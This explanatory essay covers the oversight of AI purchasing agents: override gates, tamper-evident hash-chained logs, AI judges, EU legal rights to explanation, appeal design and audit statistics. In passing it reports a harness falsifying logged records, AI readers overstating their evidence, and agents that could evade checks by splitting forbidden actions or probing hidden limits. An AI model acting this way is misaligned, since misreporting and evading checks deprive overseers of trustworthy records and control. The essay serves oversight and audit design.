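Even in a company with a good gate, an override will come too late to prevent some harms. An agent may act by a route the gate doesn't cover. A supplier may collect a direct debit that the company agreed to last month. An email may look harmless to every reviewer and turn out to have revealed a secret.

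A gate that holds every payment could be classed as prevention rather than a runtime control, in which case Nagaraj and Lee would not object to it. Either way, the benefit comes from holding the payment, and better monitoring of finished payments does not add to it. The NCSC's chief technology officer took a similar view in a statement published by NCSC in August, saying that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough".

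Nagaraj and Lee favor measures that lower the hazard rate before anything goes wrong, especially removing an agent's dangerous abilities. Monitoring has to improve whenever attackers do, but an agent that cannot make a certain kind of payment cannot make it for any attacker, however skilled.

In the purchasing company, prevention would mean letting agents draft payments but not add a supplier or change its bank details. The bank, which the agents cannot instruct, would enforce a daily limit of, say, $50,000, so the company could not lose more than that in a day, however slowly it stopped the agents. A 24-hour delay on the first payment to any new supplier would give the company a day, instead of 20 seconds, to notice a fault, decide what to do and cancel the payment, although some suppliers would sell the part to another buyer who paid at once.

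## How can an override be recorded, explained and challenged?

A supplier that loses a sale because the purchasing company held its payment will want to know why, and may think the company made a mistake. The company's auditor will want to know whether its overrides as a whole were justified. An override needs three properties to satisfy both. It is transparent if the people it affects can learn the rule and the reason. It is contestable if someone can get a review that could change the result. It is auditable if an outsider can check the decision later without taking the company's word for it.

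Each property can exist without the others. A notice that explains a hold but gives the supplier nobody to call makes the hold transparent but not contestable. A log that only the auditor may read makes the hold auditable, but doesn't help the supplier understand or challenge it.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for features like these in 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. They found clear records of what agents did in 37 documents, but a clear way to challenge an action in only one, a general work on contestable AI. One person did most of the coding, and the systems may have features that the documents leave out. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that designers consider how to log actions well before they consider how people can challenge them.

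### The override record

Suppose purchasing agent 37 proposes to pay $9,900 to a bolt supplier whose bank details changed two days ago, and the checking program blocks the payment. A full override record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Agent 37 asks to pay $9,900 for invoice 2208 to the account ending 618 | The agent's request |
| Relevant history | The supplier's account number changed on 4 October, after an email that agent 37 had read | Supplier database and agent's log |
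| Group state | Four other agents have proposed payments to the same account in the past 24 hours | Shared ledger |
| Rule and version | "New bank details", version 7 | Checking program |
| Score | 6% for a change within seven days, plus 3 points because at least three other agents are paying the same account: 9% | Checking program |
| Threshold | Block above 7.2% | Checking program |
| Decider | The checking program, with a notice to the purchasing manager | Checking program |
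| Time | 6 October, 14:20:31 | Checking program |
| Effect | The payment does not go out, and agent 37 continues with other invoices | Checking program and bank statement |
| Outcome | 7 October: the supplier confirms the new account by phone, on a number from an old contract. The payment goes out at 11:30. False stop | Reviewer |

Most of these fields follow from the scheme in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, where the engine stores each rule's inputs, the score and the decision at every step, along with the version of the rules in force. The outcome field is an addition to that scheme. Nobody knows at 14:20 whether the block is right, so a reviewer has to record the outcome later, in a new entry that leaves the original unchanged. The company needs these outcomes to calculate how often it blocks genuine payments.

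The group state has to be a copy of the data the program used at the time. If the ledger was a minute behind and showed only two other agents, the score would have been 6%, and the payment should have gone to a person for approval. An auditor who recalculated the score from today's ledger would get 9% and misjudge what the program should have done.

It also matters which system writes each entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's own log shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has none for that recipient and attachment. The firm's rule requires that permission, so this one email disproves the claim. The purchasing company should likewise have its approval system, not the agent, record who approved a payment,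 for what amount and to which account. One approval could cover a batch if it lists the payments.

Such a record contains bank details, prices and employees' names, so the company can't show all of it to everyone. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the facts about each decision widely available to auditors and restricting the underlying content to people investigating an incident. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for different readers, all tied to the same action identifier. The supplier might need to see only which payment is on hold, why, which department is responsible and how to have the hold corrected.

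### What chained hashes can prove

A company under suspicion has a motive to edit its records. Chained hashes make later edits visible. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. In a chained log, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone changes the score in entry 500 from 9% to 19% to make a doubtful block look better. The entry no longer matches h₅₀₀. If they recalculate h₅₀₀, h₅₀₁ is wrong, and so on to the end of the log. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

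Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the edit. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a checking gateway that chains its decisions this way and acknowledges that a complete rewrite is detectable only if someone outside holds the latest fingerprint. The purchasing company could email that fingerprint to its auditor every evening. The auditor could then detect changes to anything logged before the email, but not to entries made since. Some designs publish the fingerprint on a blockchain, but any outside copy will do if the company can't alter it.

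If the fingerprints form a tree instead of a single chain, a short proof can show that an entry belongs to the log without anyone reading the whole log. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs only a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events. At 2,000 payments a day, the purchasing company would take about 110 years to fill a log that size.

The chain also has to survive legal demands to delete personal data. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the sensitive content and, on a valid request, erases it but keeps the entry, so the chain stays intact.

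A hash chain cannot prove that a log entry was true when it was written, or that every event has an entry. An agent's harness usually writes its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one coding agent's harness falsify 28 records as it wrote them to a hash-chained log. The harness left out a reply from the model in half of the records and added a sentence the model never produced in the other half, and all 28 passed the chain's verification.

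Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. When the model in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Faults of this kind affected 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests. This is a serious gap for a supervisor, because a rejected action is a kind of override. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

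Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against an independent record. In one study, researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to find the altered copies. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

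Comparing the log with a second one that the researchers kept outside the harness worked far better. In one test, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, although the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.5%. All the tasks involved programming, and the researchers made the alterations themselves, so the method has not been tested against a dishonest company.

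The purchasing company's bank keeps a second record of its payments. Comparing that record with the company's log would reveal payments missing from the log and entries for payments that never happened. It would not reveal blocks missing from the log, since a blocked payment never reaches the bank. To find those, the auditor needs an independent record of what the agents asked for, such as the model provider's stored copy of each call. Every request should then match either a payment at the bank or an override in the log.

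Zhao proves a general version of this point. If the company could leave a violation out of its own log without changing any independent record, the auditor would see the same evidence whether or not the violation had happened. In that case, no reliable method could confirm a claim such as "we blocked every payment above the threshold", although a single well-documented exception can disprove it. If the evidence can neither confirm nor disprove the claim, Zhao recommends that the auditor call it undecidable and name the missing record.

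### Fixed rules and AI judges

Kaptein and colleagues argue that an override rule must be deterministic (the same inputs always give the same output) so that an auditor can recalculate the score. If the rule could return 9% on one run and 4% on the next, a mismatch between the auditor's score and the recorded one would not be evidence of an error, and the company could not say in advance what its rules would stop.

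An auditor can check whether the company followed its rule without checking whether the rule was any good. For example, version 7 of the bank-details rule would block the genuine bolt supplier every time, and an auditor would confirm each time that the rule had worked as written.

The main reason to use an AI model as the judge is that it can deal with situations nobody foresaw. Suppose an invoice arrives with a note asking the company to pay a "sister firm" this month because of a tax inspection. No database field has changed, so no rule about bank details applies, but an AI model may well recognise a common kind of fraud. Some rules are also hard to write as a calculation. Zhao's example is a rule against disclosing identifying information, because applying it depends on what a text means.

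A company can combine fixed rules with AI evaluators, and Cheng and colleagues propose using the rules for explicit prohibitions and the evaluators for ambiguous cases. Their sample log records an evaluator's answer and the reason for it. The evaluator only had to confirm that an email draft existed, which ordinary software could have done, so the example shows the format of such a record but not how well it would work for a difficult judgement.

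Kaptein and colleagues fit AI judges into their scheme by treating the judge's answer as one more step in the agent's path, to which a fixed rule applies. For instance, the answer "this note resembles an impersonation attempt" might add 5 points to the score. The record would include everything the judge read, its instructions, the exact model version and its full answer. An auditor could reproduce everything that followed from the answer, and could show a person the same material and ask whether the answer was reasonable.

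An AI judge's decision is still hard to reproduce. Suppose the judge would block a payment on 70% of runs. Two runs would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so an auditor would learn very little from repeating the run once. After twenty repeats, the auditor would see that the decision was close, which is a good reason to give the case to a person. The auditor can run these repeats only while the provider still offers that version of the model.

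The judge's recorded reason is useful because a supplier can dispute it, but it may not describe what led the model to its answer. In the *Hearsay* experiments, AI readers had to quote the evidence for their answers and say where it came from. They overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their quotations that had independent support.

It makes sense for the purchasing company to let the AI judge refer a payment to a person for review, but never release one that a written rule has blocked. Any decision the judge made that couldn't be reproduced would then cause only a short delay.

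### Legal rights to a record, an explanation and a review

European law covers parts of this, mostly for decisions about individuals. *Article 12* of the AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's official text, requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risky situations and to monitor the system in use. This logging duty probably covers overrides, though the article doesn't refer to them. As Zhao points out, the article also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The duty applies from the same postponed dates in 2027 and 2028 as the duty to provide a stop button.

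*Article 86* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) gives a person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a system in one of the listed high-risk uses, other than critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

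The right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that this summer's amendments did not change the Act's general starting date. If that date is right, people could ask for explanations more than a year before the law requires the logs that would support them.

Article 86 does not include a right to have the decision changed. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must at least be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes further for a narrower group of decisions. Its Article 22 restricts decisions made by software with no human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where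 a company relies on a contract or consent to make such decisions, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

Neither right would help the bolt supplier, because buying bolts isn't a high-risk use and the GDPR doesn't protect companies. A self-employed supplier might have a claim if the lost payment was serious enough. If supervising software removed a job applicant from the ranking made by the company's hiring agents, she could ask for an explanation under Article 86, provided the software counts as part of the hiring system. The purchasing company would have to create an appeal for its suppliers, either voluntarily or by contract.

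### Designing an appeal

Researchers on contestable AI see an appeal as only one part of the design. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes a definition by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, who call AI contestable when it is "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its lifecycle. Their framework lists five system features and six development practices, but nobody had validated it when the 2023 paper appeared. The definition implies that suppliers and departments should be able to object to a rule before it takes effect, as well as to the blocks it later causes. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, say that the design of the process affects whether people consider it fair.

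The largest working example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets users challenge online platforms' decisions to remove content or suspend accounts. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* explains that platforms must tell users about three routes: the platform's own appeal system, an independent dispute body and the courts. The dispute bodies are free for users. Their decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

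Many of these appeals succeed. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so these figures are not error rates for all decisions.

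Some reversals may also be weak evidence that the original decision was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of the independent bodies, reports a large number of "default decisions", in which the centre ruled for the user because the platform had not supplied the content. A YouTube spokesperson told Courthouse News that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. Whether or not that is true, a reviewer can't judge a case without access to the record, so the purchasing company should settle the terms of access before the first appeal.

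The manager who operates agent 37 might appeal the block because she wants her bolts. The department the agent buys for, which is its principal, might also appeal, as might the supplier, an outside party that wants to be paid. All three should have the right to appeal, because each may know something the others don't. The agent could supply evidence but should not bring appeals, since 100 agents could easily flood the reviewer. People can misuse appeals too. *DSA appeals do they work*, a blog analysis of the platforms' own figures, finds that platforms suspend far more people for junk appeals than for junk reports.

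The stop should normally stay in place during the appeal. With a 9% chance of fraud, paying at once would lose $891 on average. If each day's delay to a genuine order costs $100, holding the payment costs an average of $91 a day, plus $20 for a phone call to the supplier. Holding is cheaper if the reviewer reaches the right answer within about nine days. But the delay is worthwhile only because someone uses it to check whether the order is genuine, so the company should set a much shorter deadline, perhaps one working day. An order for the last available stock of a vital part would need an answer within an hour.

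The company also has to decide what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. A good default is to pass the case to a named senior person and have the company pay the supplier interest for the delay. Releasing the money automatically would invite fraudsters to submit more appeals than the reviewer could handle, and simply continuing the hold would let the company win by doing nothing.

The reviewer should work outside the purchasing department and should not have ordered the block or written the rule. If the appeal succeeds, the company should release the payment, and it may also owe a late fee. It should correct the supplier's file so that the next invoice doesn't trigger the same block. It should then look for other payments that version 7 blocked for the same reason, because most of the affected suppliers will not have appealed.

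The supplier needs both an explanation and a justification from the company. The explanation is that the rule produced the block because the supplier's account number had changed within a week and several payments were going to the new account. The justification is why the company considers that rule reasonable, for example because a fraud costs about 100 times as much as a day's delay. The supplier can accept the explanation and still dispute the justification.

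Freezing a whole group calls for a different kind of appeal, one that can release some agents and leave the rest frozen. If 100 agents are frozen, a department might argue that its ten run on another model and so can't share the suspected fault. The reviewer could then release those ten, but only if the record of the freeze lists every agent with its model, its unfinished work and the reason it was included. Where several principals share the risk, a successful appeal may also change how they divide the cost.

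### The objection to publishing thresholds

One objection to this openness is that people and agents will aim just below any threshold they know about. If the company announces that payments of $10,000 or more need approval, it can expect more invoices for amounts like $9,950.

Kaptein and colleagues' framework assumes that agents don't plan around the checking engine. They consider this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. An agent with a long memory, access to its own scores and a goal that conflicts with the rules could learn to take steps that each score low but together achieve something forbidden. They suggest scoring a simulated continuation of the agent's plan as well as its next step, but leave open whether this would bring back the unpredictability that fixed rules are meant to avoid.

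Keeping a payment limit secret offers less protection than it seems to. An agent that can see which payments succeed could locate a limit between $0 and $10,000 to within $10 in about ten attempts, by halving the range each time. Secrecy would mainly keep the limit from honest suppliers, who don't run such tests.

Rules can also be made harder to exploit, even when everyone knows them. A limit on the total paid to a supplier in a month removes the benefit of splitting an invoice. Random checks on payments below the threshold also help. If the company checks 5% of small payments, a fraud split into three payments has a 14% chance of facing at least one check, and a fraud split into ten has a 40% chance.

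The log can make random checks compatible with deterministic rules. Each morning, the program could choose a long secret number, record its hash in the log, and use the number to select which payments to check. Nobody could predict the selection, but when the program reveals the number the next day, an auditor can confirm that it matches the hash and reproduce the selection.

A published threshold can help reveal evasion. If an auditor finds 30 payments between $9,000 and $9,500 but 120 between $9,500 and $10,000, someone is probably keeping payments just under the $10,000 limit.

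Some information can stay private. The supplier needs to know that changed bank details caused the block and how to prove the new details are genuine, but not that the change scored 6% and the other payments 3 points. The auditor needs the exact figures and can keep them confidential.

### Auditing what the company allowed

An auditor who examines only overrides will find payments that the company wrongly blocked, but not fraudulent payments that it allowed, because those were not overridden.

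| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Allowed | 40 | 39,560 | 39,600 |

Suppose also that suppliers appeal 50 of the blocks and win 45. The company could publish any of four error rates for the same month.

| Measure | Result | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals that succeed | 90% | The appeals |
| Blocks that were wrong | 60% | A follow-up call on every block |
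| Genuine payments blocked | 0.6% | Follow-up calls and a sample of allowed payments |
| Frauds missed | 20% | Follow-up calls and a sample of allowed payments |

A company could look excellent by publishing only the third figure, or incompetent by publishing only the first. The 60% is less alarming than it sounds, because the 240 wrong blocks cost $24,000 at $100 each, while the 160 right ones prevented losses of almost $1.6 million. If the company raised its threshold just to improve that figure, it would probably lose more to fraud. It should therefore publish all four figures, with the assumed cost of each kind of error.

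The fourth figure is the hardest to obtain. Only about one allowed payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 74% chance of finding no fraud. Checking mainly payments that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. If 30 of the 40 missed frauds were among 1,600 such payments, a random sample of 300 from that group would contain five or six on average. The auditor would then have to scale the result up to the whole group, and still check some low-scoring payments to find frauds that the rules don't detect at all.

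The company should report these rates separately for fixed rules, AI judges and people, and for each version of a rule. Otherwise, accurate software could mask a careless reviewer's mistakes. The company should also publish how many decisions the auditor could not check because a record was missing. *Report Appeals*, from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, is a simple model for reporting appeals. It gives the number received, the outcomes and the median response time.

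Sampling individual payments will still miss most dangers that arise from several payments combined. If 40 agents each paid a deposit to the same doubtful supplier, an auditor who checked a random 1% of payments would have only a 6% chance of seeing at least two of those deposits. The auditor should therefore also choose some suppliers at random and examine every payment to them, whichever agents made it.
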